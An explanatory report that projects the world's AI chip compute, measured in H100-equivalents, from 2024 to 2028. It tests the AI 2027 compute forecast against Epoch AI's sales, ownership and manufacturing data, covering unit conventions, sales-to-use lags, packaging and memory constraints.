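# Projecting world AI compute and a leading developer's share of it, 2024 to 2028

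## What is counted, and the steps of a projection

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. These chips multiply and add long lists of numbers very fast, doing many operations at once. A language model is made up of billions of numbers, and both training it and generating its answers consist of this arithmetic. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but much less efficiently. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand.

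Forecasters treat the world's total of these chips as an input to AI progress because a developer with more of them can train bigger models, try more research ideas and serve more customers. Compute is also the largest expense. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Compute is also easier to count than good ideas, because a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips, and the big chip sellers publish their revenues. But a compute forecast is not a capability forecast, because better methods can get more out of the same chips, and counting hardware doesn't show how quickly those methods will come.

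### The AI 2027 compute forecast and the data to test it

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI systems take over most of AI research in the course of 2027. Romeo Dean (2025), in a supplement called *Compute Forecast*, projected the hardware behind the scenario and showed the arithmetic at each step. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. The two or three largest developers would each have 15–20% of it by then, up from 5–10%. Dean describes the estimates of world production and its distribution among companies as "relatively informed" and independent of the scenario, but warns that the later parts are "far more conditional" on the fast progress it assumes. Those parts cover how the leading company divides its compute, how it automates research, and what it spends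 and earns. Dean is less cautious in the status labels at the head of each part, calling only the division of compute a best guess and the two parts after it "uncertain but informed". The warning is more accurate, because those two parts use the guessed division as an input.

Most of the outside measurements come from Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of how much compute exists (*AI Chip Sales*), who has bought it (*AI Chip Owners*) and who runs work on it (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Chipmakers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI infers them from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports, and the top of most of its ranges for chip sales is about twice the bottom. These measurements are not fully independent of Dean's projection, because Dean took the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI, along with some of the evidence on who owned what at the start of 2024. Agreement between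 the two about the starting point therefore proves little, and the projection has to be tested against chips sold after April 2025.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak processing speed. They use the H100 because it was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e, and about 1.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one million H100e.

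A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the number of operations per second, with some loss of accuracy. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers, so anyone calculating a conversion rate has to choose which speed to use.

Epoch AI uses each chip's peak 8-bit rate, reasoning that 8-bit arithmetic is now common both in running models and in training them at the major developers. It divides that rate by 1,979 trillion and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For chips with no 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit rate.

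Dean uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from American export-control law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it works out as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

and where a chip has several modes, the highest result counts. For the H100 this gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the 16-bit mode gives practically the same answer. Multiplying by the bits cancels the speed gained by dropping them. So the two conventions agree for any chip whose speed exactly doubles each time the bits halve.

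They diverge when a designer gives one mode extra speed, as Nvidia did with the GB300, a late version of its Blackwell generation. The speeds in the table come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The last three columns are calculated from those speeds.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | 4-bit speed (trillion/s) | TPP | H100e by TPP | H100e by 8-bit speed |
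|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | none | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

A million GB300s are thus 3.8 million or 2.5 million H100e, depending on the convention. The difference matters because, by Epoch AI's estimate, the B300, the chip inside these systems, made up the majority of Nvidia's AI chip revenue by late 2025. The 8-bit figure seems better for training, because industry experts IFP asked in 2025 knew of no company that was using the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic in training.

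Dean's and Epoch AI's measures differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Dean's table of Nvidia chips uses 16-bit speeds and rates the B200 at 2.5 times an H100, the same ratio that the 8-bit method gives the closely related GB200. The two sets of totals can therefore be compared fairly, as long as no one recounts the world's GB300s strictly according to the export rule.

The two counts also include slightly different chips. Dean counts any chip with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of chip, or roughly a quarter of an H100 or better. Epoch AI counts the products of the largest designers and leaves out small programmes, such as Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips.

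Under any convention, an H100e measures theoretical speed. Dean assumes that chips reach 30% to 40% of that speed in real work. Epoch AI also cautions that the unit suits training better than running finished models, where the speed of a chip's memory often matters more.

### Stock and additions, owners and users

The compute stock is everything that exists on a given date. Compute additions are what manufacturers sell, or data centres install, during a period. In Dean's table the stock stands at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, additions during 2025 come to 11 million, and the stock at the end of 2025 is 18 million. (The sum is really 19.5 million. Rounding or retired chips could explain the difference. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips at all, because they are few beside the new ones.)

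People sometimes confuse growth in annual additions with growth in the stock. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Dean projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year. Both figures can be right. If the stock is 10 million and the year's additions are 10 million, the stock ends the year at 20 million. If additions then grow 2.5-fold to 25 million, the stock reaches 45 million the next year, a 2.25-fold rise. If additions keep growing at the same pace, the stock's annual growth gradually rises towards 2.5-fold.

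Epoch AI's sales data count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. The campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates the difference between chips sold and chips in use. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) concludes that Amazon had very likely acquired a million Trainium2 chips for the site by early January 2026, though without confirmation that all of them were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the number deployed there at the end of 2025 at about 700,000, or 470,000 H100e. Some of that gap may be a revised estimate, but a delay between purchase and first use is normal, typically about a quarter of a year in Epoch AI's model of OpenAI.

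AI compute can be counted by who owns the chips or by who runs work on them, often as a tenant. Colossus 1, a data centre that reached 200,000 H100e in February 2025, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user, so its compute is credited to SpaceXAI in a table of owners and to Anthropic in a table of users. The two counts also differ greatly across the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of what it used, yet it had the use of about 1.74 million H100e, the highest central estimate for any developer in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). DeepMind, Google's own laboratory, has the use of only part of its parent's enormous fleet, because Google rents some of it to other companies and needs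 some for its other businesses.

AI progress depends on the compute developers use, so a developer's compute share is the compute it can use divided by the world's stock at the same date. Dean estimates that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which was roughly 5% of the world's stock of 8.5 million. Dividing by the stock a year later would wrongly give 2.6%. A subtler mistake is to divide a developer's running chips by all chips sold. If manufacturers have sold 20 million H100e but only 18 million are running, a developer with 1.8 million running has a 10% share, but dividing by the total sold would give 9%.

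### The multiplication

With these terms fixed, a projection of one company's compute is a product of three numbers:

**compute for a purpose = world stock × the developer's share × the fraction given to that purpose**

If the world stock is 20 million H100e and the leading developer can use 10% of it, the developer has 2 million H100e available. If it gives 40% of that to training, it trains with 800,000 H100e.

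Dean calculates the size of the scenario's training runs this way. Agent-1 is a fictional model that the leading company trains between July 2025 and February 2026. The inputs are a world stock of 18 million H100e over the period, a company share of 9% and a training fraction of 40%, which multiply to about 650,000 H100e. Each H100e performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 30% of peak, the rate in Dean's table of compute use, eight months of training takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which matches the forecast's figure for Agent-1. Dean considers the parts of the forecast that supply the first two inputs informed, but calls the part that supplies the 40% a best guess. The size of the training run is proportional to each of the three inputs.

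Growth rates multiply in the same way. If the world stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share grows 1.5-fold a year, the leader's compute grows 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year. Over three years it grows about 38-fold, which Dean rounds to 40, or roughly 10 from the growing stock times 4 from the growing share. Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. In the part on training runs, Dean has the share growing 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, which reduces the three-year growth from 38-fold to 31-fold.

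Dean projects that the share of the leader's compute used for training runs will fall from 40% in 2024 to 20% in late 2027. Because this share halves, the company's compute for training grows only about 19-fold while its total compute grows about 38-fold. If the share stayed constant, both would grow by the same factor.

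## Estimating how much AI compute exists

No one publishes an official figure for the world's AI compute stock, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip makers' revenue. It takes each maker's AI revenue, splits it among the chips on sale that quarter, and divides by estimated prices to get the number of units sold. It then converts the units to H100e and adds up the makers. The total includes chips that are waiting for installation and chips that owners have retired, so an analyst has to subtract both to estimate how much compute is running.

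### Nvidia, worked through for one quarter

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Its data centre division sells networking equipment and "compute", meaning chips and the computers around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses only the compute revenue, which has been 80–85% of the division's total in recent years. It assumes that 95–99% of this revenue comes from hardware rather than software or cloud services.

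Nvidia doesn't regularly break this revenue down by chip, but its executives give many details on earnings calls. For example, they said the B300 had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales in the quarter ending in October 2025. Prices come from news reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

The table covers July to September 2025 and uses the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI has since updated the database, most recently on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules.

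| Chip | Sales ($ billion) | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 23.3 | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | 12.8 | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 3.2 | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 | 0.2 | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| All Nvidia | 39.5 | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

In the first row, $23.3 billion divided by $43,000 per chip gives 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they equal 1.37 million H100e.

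Epoch AI calculates the sales column by multiplying units by price, so the column can't be used to check the method. But its total for February to October 2025 is about $105 billion, and Nvidia reported $111 billion of compute revenue for those nine months. Software and cloud services would explain part of the difference.

Price is the least certain input. Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes parts that aren't AI chips, and big customers negotiate undisclosed discounts. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 sells for between $38,000 and $49,000. The quarter's B300 revenue would pay for 612,000 chips at the lower price and 475,000 at the higher. The published 90% interval is slightly wider, at 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e.

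### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs mainly for its own data centres and did not sell them until 2026, so there is no sales revenue to start from. But it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip and networking revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

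Neither company publishes the price of a TPU either. Epoch AI therefore adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at 50–65%:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPUv7, this method gives a median price of $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000 for the same chip. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

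For July to September 2025, the calculation gives about 729,000 TPUv6e and 51,000 TPUv7, at a total cost of about $3.6 billion. Google paid around $4,500 per H100e, while Nvidia's customers paid about $16,600. The only margin Google pays is its supplier's, which is much smaller than Nvidia's. An estimate based on spending alone would therefore greatly underestimate Google's compute.

Estimates for the other chipmakers involve more guesswork. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI guesses that the AI chips made up 40–53% of the data centre division's $4.34 billion revenue in that quarter. Amazon gives no revenue breakdown, so the main evidence is a February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI spreads over 2024 and 2025 using analysts' production estimates. For Huawei, it combines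 other analysts' unit counts to get about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

| Maker, July–September 2025 | Chips | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2.37 |
| Google | 781,000 | 0.80 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 0.39 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 0.20 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 0.13 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 3.89 |

The Amazon row is out of date. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 300,000 Trainium2 chips for the quarter, or 0.2 million H100e, which lowers the total to around 3.7 million.

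### How far off the total could be

The width of the intervals varies a lot by maker. For the main Nvidia chips, they extend about 15–20% either side of the central estimate. For the TPUv7, which was then just entering production, the top of the range is more than three times the bottom. Epoch AI gives no interval for Trainium2 and calls its unit ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled". Adding up many quarters reduces these errors less than it would if they were independent. If the assumed price of a B300 is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in every quarter, so the errors don't cancel out.

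Nvidia has provided one outside check. Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. (His slide said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the model because the estimate was adjusted. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug in January 2026 pushed it above Nvidia's number, and the researchers then raised their assumed prices slightly, which lowered it again. Blackwell is the fairer test, and the model's estimate for it is about 15% low. Using Huang's counts for both generations would add about 0.9 million H100e to the world total, or roughly 5%.

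The database's revisions also show how large the errors can get. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%, mostly because it now assumed Google had switched to faster models sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose only 5%. In March it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's statement. The two changes were roughly 0.8 million H100e each and happened to offset each other, so the world total barely moved. This is a reason to trust the total more than the estimate for any one maker other than Nvidia.

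### From sold to running

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the total sold by an earlier date to estimate how much of this compute was in operation. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to first use, the compute running at the end of December is what had been sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it is 12 million.

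The lag matters this much because the stock is growing fast. A stock that triples every year was 24% smaller one quarter ago and 42% smaller two quarters ago. A three-month delay would make little difference to the estimate if sales were flat and the stock were already large.

There is little evidence on the true lag. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was citing weeks, which suggests a lag of one quarter or less. But Nvidia can book a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, and CoreWeave's figure leaves out the time between then and delivery to the cloud company. There may also be a small error in the other direction, because if Amazon's "landed" chips were already running, applying a lag to them subtracts too much. One quarter seems the most reasonable default, which makes 16 million the best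 single figure for the end of 2025 and 12 million a low case.

These totals still include retired chips, but so far they make little difference. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. The chips it counts from 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, removing them would lower the total by only 8%. Retirements will matter more from 2028, when the much larger batches from 2024 and 2025 start to reach the same age.

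### The total in 2026

Manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives about 31 million by mid-2026.

The firmest estimate for July to September 2026 is for Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in those months, with a combined compute of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter. That is almost the same number of chips as a year earlier, so nearly all of the 2.5-fold growth in compute over the year came from faster chips.

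Broadcom's accounts fit this estimate reasonably well. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the fiscal third quarter at $16.7 billion. If 65% of that still came from custom chips, they brought in about $11 billion, and 800,000 TPUs at $12,000 each would account for $9.6 billion. The remainder has to cover other customers, and there are now more of them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, so analysts can no longer treat nearly all of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue as Google's.

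Nvidia's third-quarter sales are harder to estimate. When Epoch AI published its growth estimate in late October, Nvidia's latest accounts ended in July and included no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If quarterly sales across all makers kept growing at their recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, they came to roughly 9 million H100e in the third quarter. Total sales by the end of September 2026 would then be about 40 million H100e, of which about 31 million would be running if chips enter use one quarter after they are sold.

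### The starting point of AI 2027

Dean's forecast starts from 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million at the end of 2024, both well above the figures from sales data. In the table, Epoch AI's figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of its January 2026 rows. The Trainium2 correction would reduce the 6.9 million by a little over 0.1 million.

| End of year | Dean (million H100e) | Epoch AI, sold | Epoch AI, running after one quarter |
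|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 18 (projected) | 20 | 16 |

Dean based his production figures on Nvidia's shipments. He estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and that this was about 60% of the market, with Google's TPUs making up most of the rest, for a total of 2 million. For 2024 he assumed a similar Nvidia share and a total of 5 million. But a stock of 4 million at the end of 2023, with only 2 million produced that year, implies another 2 million from before 2023, and Dean gives no production estimate for those years. He supports the 4 million with estimates of what individual companies owned, which fall in the middle of ranges from an earlier Epoch AI report. For the beginning of 2024, that report gave Google a range of 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e and Amazon the same, with a lower range of 150,000 to 600,000 for Microsoft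 and also for Meta. The four ranges add up to between 1.1 and 4 million. So the disagreement is partly between an older Epoch AI estimate, based on what companies owned, and a newer one based on sales.

The gap at the end of 2023 is about 2.4 million H100e, of which 1.7 million comes from chips sold before that year. Epoch AI's count, which starts with Nvidia in early 2022 and Google in late 2022, includes only 0.3 million H100e from before 2023. It certainly misses some older chips, but the pre-2023 total of 2 million implied by the gap is hard to believe. The best chip widely sold at the time was the A100, worth about 0.32 H100e, so 2 million H100e would be more than 6 million A100s. At $12,000 each, those would have cost about $76 billion, while Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. In an older Epoch AI count, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips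 has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, everything Nvidia sold before 2022 would add only about 0.2 million H100e.

The other 0.7 million of the gap comes from 2023 itself, mostly from chips made by companies other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's data show 1.1 million H100e for Nvidia that year, against Dean's 1.2 million. Prices alone could explain that difference, since Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, and the bottom of that range would yield another 0.1 million chips from the same revenue. For other makers, Dean's 60% rule leaves 0.8 million H100e, while Epoch AI counts 0.2 million, all of it Google's, because its data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024. Epoch AI considers the omission minor, putting those three makers at less than 10% of production in early 2024. But even after the Trainium2 correction, its own data show them with nearly a fifth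 of that quarter's compute. Applying those two percentages to 2023 would put the missing sales between 0.1 and 0.3 million H100e.

If we add chips from the missing makers and some older chips, about 2 million H100e looks like a better baseline for the end of 2023 than either published number. For the end of 2024, the baseline looks like about 7 million.

The two sources nearly agree on production during 2024. Epoch AI's rows add up to 5.3 million H100e, or about 5.2 million after the correction, and Nvidia's share is 63%. The forecast's excess at the end of 2024 is therefore carried over from 2023. It shrinks quickly as a proportion of the total, since each year's production is much larger than the existing stock, but it affects any growth rate calculated from 2023.

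### Who owns the chips, and what is hard to see

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of AI compute from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It puts Google's share at about a quarter of the compute sold, or 5 million H100e, and Meta's at about a tenth. Google leads because of its own TPUs.

Dean reached a similar result with a different method, using the research firm Omdia's estimates of server spending. He estimates that in 2024 Google added 1 million H100e, Microsoft 800,000, Amazon 700,000 and Meta 550,000. Together these additions equal 61% of the year's production, not counting Oracle.

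Epoch AI assigns some chips to owners using simple rules, described in its *Methodology* (2026) for chip owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It assigns most AMD chips to Meta and Microsoft, based on estimates for 2024 that it extended to 2025. The TPU rule was reliable through 2025 but becomes unreliable in 2026, when Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic. The ownership series starts only in 2024 because Epoch AI found the shares too unstable before it had a full year of data on Google's chips.

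China is the region with the largest gap in the data. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the analysis firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI favors the higher figure, which it converts to 530,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100e at most. Using it would greatly change an estimate of China's own chipmaking but would lower the world total of 20 million H100e by only 2%. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, equivalent to less than 30,000 H100e.

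A smuggled chip is counted under the wrong country or owner, but it is still in the world total because Nvidia receives the same revenue wherever the chip ends up. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Customs records are likely to miss smuggled goods, so the Chinese share could well be higher. Dean put China's use at 14% at the end of 2024, but he included chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore that he thought Chinese companies were renting or smuggling out.

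Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi chips, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. It guesses that together they make up less than 10% of the stock. Meta has said that it deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

The best way to fix most of these problems would be to find the chips in actual buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. Estimates for the rest still depend on sales figures and an assumed lag.

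## Projecting production from chip performance, packaging and memory

Sales data show how much compute exists now, but a forecast to 2028 is mostly about chips that no one has made yet. One way to project them is to look at the factories. Chip and memory makers have to order equipment and put up buildings long before they can raise output, so their plans contain information about the next few years that past sales don't. Dean uses this approach and splits the growth of production into two parts:

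**growth in H100e produced = growth in performance per unit of chip area × growth in chip area produced**

Dean expects performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the area produced to grow 1.65-fold. Total performance produced would then grow 2.23-fold a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25. In the table, one unit of area is the area of silicon in one H100.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
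|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (million units) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Output (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |

Each output figure is roughly the product of the two above it. For 2025, 1.22 × 9 million gives 11 million H100e. The performance trend alone would reach 2.2 in 2027, but Dean raises it to 2.4 because leading AI companies in the AI 2027 scenario design specialised chips with the help of their own AI. Without this increase, output in 2027 would be 55 million H100e.

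### Performance, and the trap of the larger chip

TSMC can process and package a limited amount of silicon, and bigger chips use more of it. If its factories can make a million H100-sized pieces, that is enough for a million H100s, or a million H100e. A B200 uses two such pieces and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the same silicon makes 500,000 B200s, or about 1.25 million H100e, a gain of 25%. Multiplying the million pieces by the 2.5 from Nvidia's data sheet would give 2.5 million H100e, twice the correct figure, because each B200 uses two pieces.

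Dean avoids counting the growth in chip area twice when projecting Nvidia's Rubin. The forecast gives Rubin six times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the silicon area, so performance per unit of area rises 2.5-fold. Over three years that is 1.36-fold a year, in line with Dean's trend of 1.35-fold. Using the whole sixfold gain would put growth at 1.8-fold a year. With area growing 1.65-fold a year, production would then rise 27-fold in three years instead of 11-fold.

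Blackwell fell short of the trend. It is 2.53 times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit precision but uses twice as much silicon, so speed per unit of silicon rose 26% over about two years, or 12% a year. Nvidia made both generations on versions of the same TSMC process, so most of the extra speed had to come from extra silicon.

The average chip nevertheless improved about as fast as Dean projected. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.9 million units of chip area from July to September 2025, counting each Blackwell as two units, and 2.37 million H100e. That is 1.24 H100e per unit, close to Dean's 1.22 for the year. The average could rise faster than the performance of the best chip because newer chips were replacing much older ones. But Blackwells already made up 86% of the chips Nvidia sold that quarter, so replacing older chips can raise the average only a little more.

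Rubin therefore has to supply most of the next increase. If Blackwell delivers 1.26 H100e per unit of area and Rubin delivers 2.5, Rubin needs to make up about 30% of the area produced in 2026 for the average to reach Dean's 1.64. For the average to reach 2.4 in 2027, Rubin needs to make up more than 90%. Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 included no Rubin sales, and in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin over the year. Dean's 2026 figure looks several months too early, at least at 16-bit speeds. Rubin could rate much higher at lower precision, as the GB300 does under the export rule. At 4 H100e per unit of area, Rubin would need to make up only 14% of the area produced in 2026.

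TSMC's later processes offer smaller gains than the 1.7-fold that Dean credits to the move from the 4-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one (N3). The next process, N2, went into mass production at the end of 2025, and AMD plans to use it for the computing parts of its MI400. TSMC plans to produce its successor, A14, in volume from 2028. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), A14 is 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power and close to 20% denser. A designer who got the full benefit of both improvements would gain only about 1.4-fold per unit of area, from a step that takes two to three years. To keep up gains of 35% a year, chip designers will have to find more than half of the improvement elsewhere, for example in simpler number formats or chips specialised for running trained models.

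### Packaging: doubling, then dividing by 1.2

The area term depends on processor silicon, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A finished AI chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits output. Dean expected packaging and memory to be the scarce inputs through 2027.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) and places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections than ordinary packaging. Dean notes reports that CoWoS capacity grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024 and that TSMC planned 1.6-fold growth a year through 2026. Expecting TSMC to beat its plan, Dean assumes that capacity doubles every year. The forecast then divides by 1.2 a year for manufacturing difficulty, meaning that more chips fail or that TSMC has to rebuild its lines for more complicated packages:

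2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67, which Dean rounds to 1.65

Both adjustments are judgments, and they nearly cancel. The result is almost the same as the 1.6 TSMC had announced.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports for year-end capacity through 2025. The table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report. The 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which reports market talk. A year's output depends on capacity throughout the year, so the third column averages the figures for the start and end of each year.

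| Year | CoWoS capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | Average over the year | Growth in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 26,000 | |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 54,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 100,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 165,000 | 1.65-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 230,000 | 1.4-fold |

Dean's doubling was about right for 2025 and 2026. The planned growth of 1.6-fold a year would have reached only 96,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

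The deduction for difficulty looks too large for packaging. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS yields, the share of packages that work, were above 98% by May 2026, and they had risen to reach that level. If falling yields alone accounted for a factor of 1.2 a year, a line that started at 98% would fall to 57% after three years. Epoch AI notes that the more complex version of CoWoS used for Blackwell had trouble at first, but a design change fixed it by late 2024.

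Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Fewer big packages fit on each packaging wafer, but the area of computing silicon per wafer falls only if memory and other parts take up a growing share of the package. If a package is bigger because it holds more processors, Dean's unit of area already accounts for the increase.

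### Memory

Dean uses the same arithmetic for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Production had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and the leading supplier, SK Hynix, projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean assumed a doubling, reduced by a factor of 1.2 to account for the difficulty of moving from stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16.

The HBM market roughly doubled in value, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The HBM used by the four big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) grew faster, from about $12 billion to $31.5 billion, or 2.6-fold, because the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024 and freed up supply that Chinese companies had been buying. Epoch AI estimates that the four took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure is sensitive to its assumptions about Nvidia's inventory,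 but even if it is several points too high, the four have little share left to gain, so their supply can now grow only about as fast as world production.

The 1.2 makes more sense for memory than for packaging, partly because newer chips carry more memory per unit of area, a reason Dean doesn't give. An H100 has 80 GB, while a B300 has 288 GB across two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the H100's. That is 144 GB per piece, or 1.8 times as much memory for the same area. Over two to three years, this is an increase of 1.2- to 1.35-fold a year. If HBM production doubles annually, chip area therefore grows only 1.5- to 1.65-fold a year.

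Making HBM is also getting harder. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes up about three times as much wafer space per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation Rubin uses. An increase from three to four alone would require a third more wafers for the same number of bits. Manufacturers also struggle to reach the HBM4 speeds Nvidia wants without many failures.

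HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that it rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The ranges for the two dates are 48–56% and 60–67% if only the price of memory is uncertain, but they would overlap if every component's cost were off in the least favourable direction at once. A rising cost share does not by itself prove a shortage, since a B300's memory would cost more than an H100's even if memory prices stayed flat. There is better evidence in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which describes all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and reports that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

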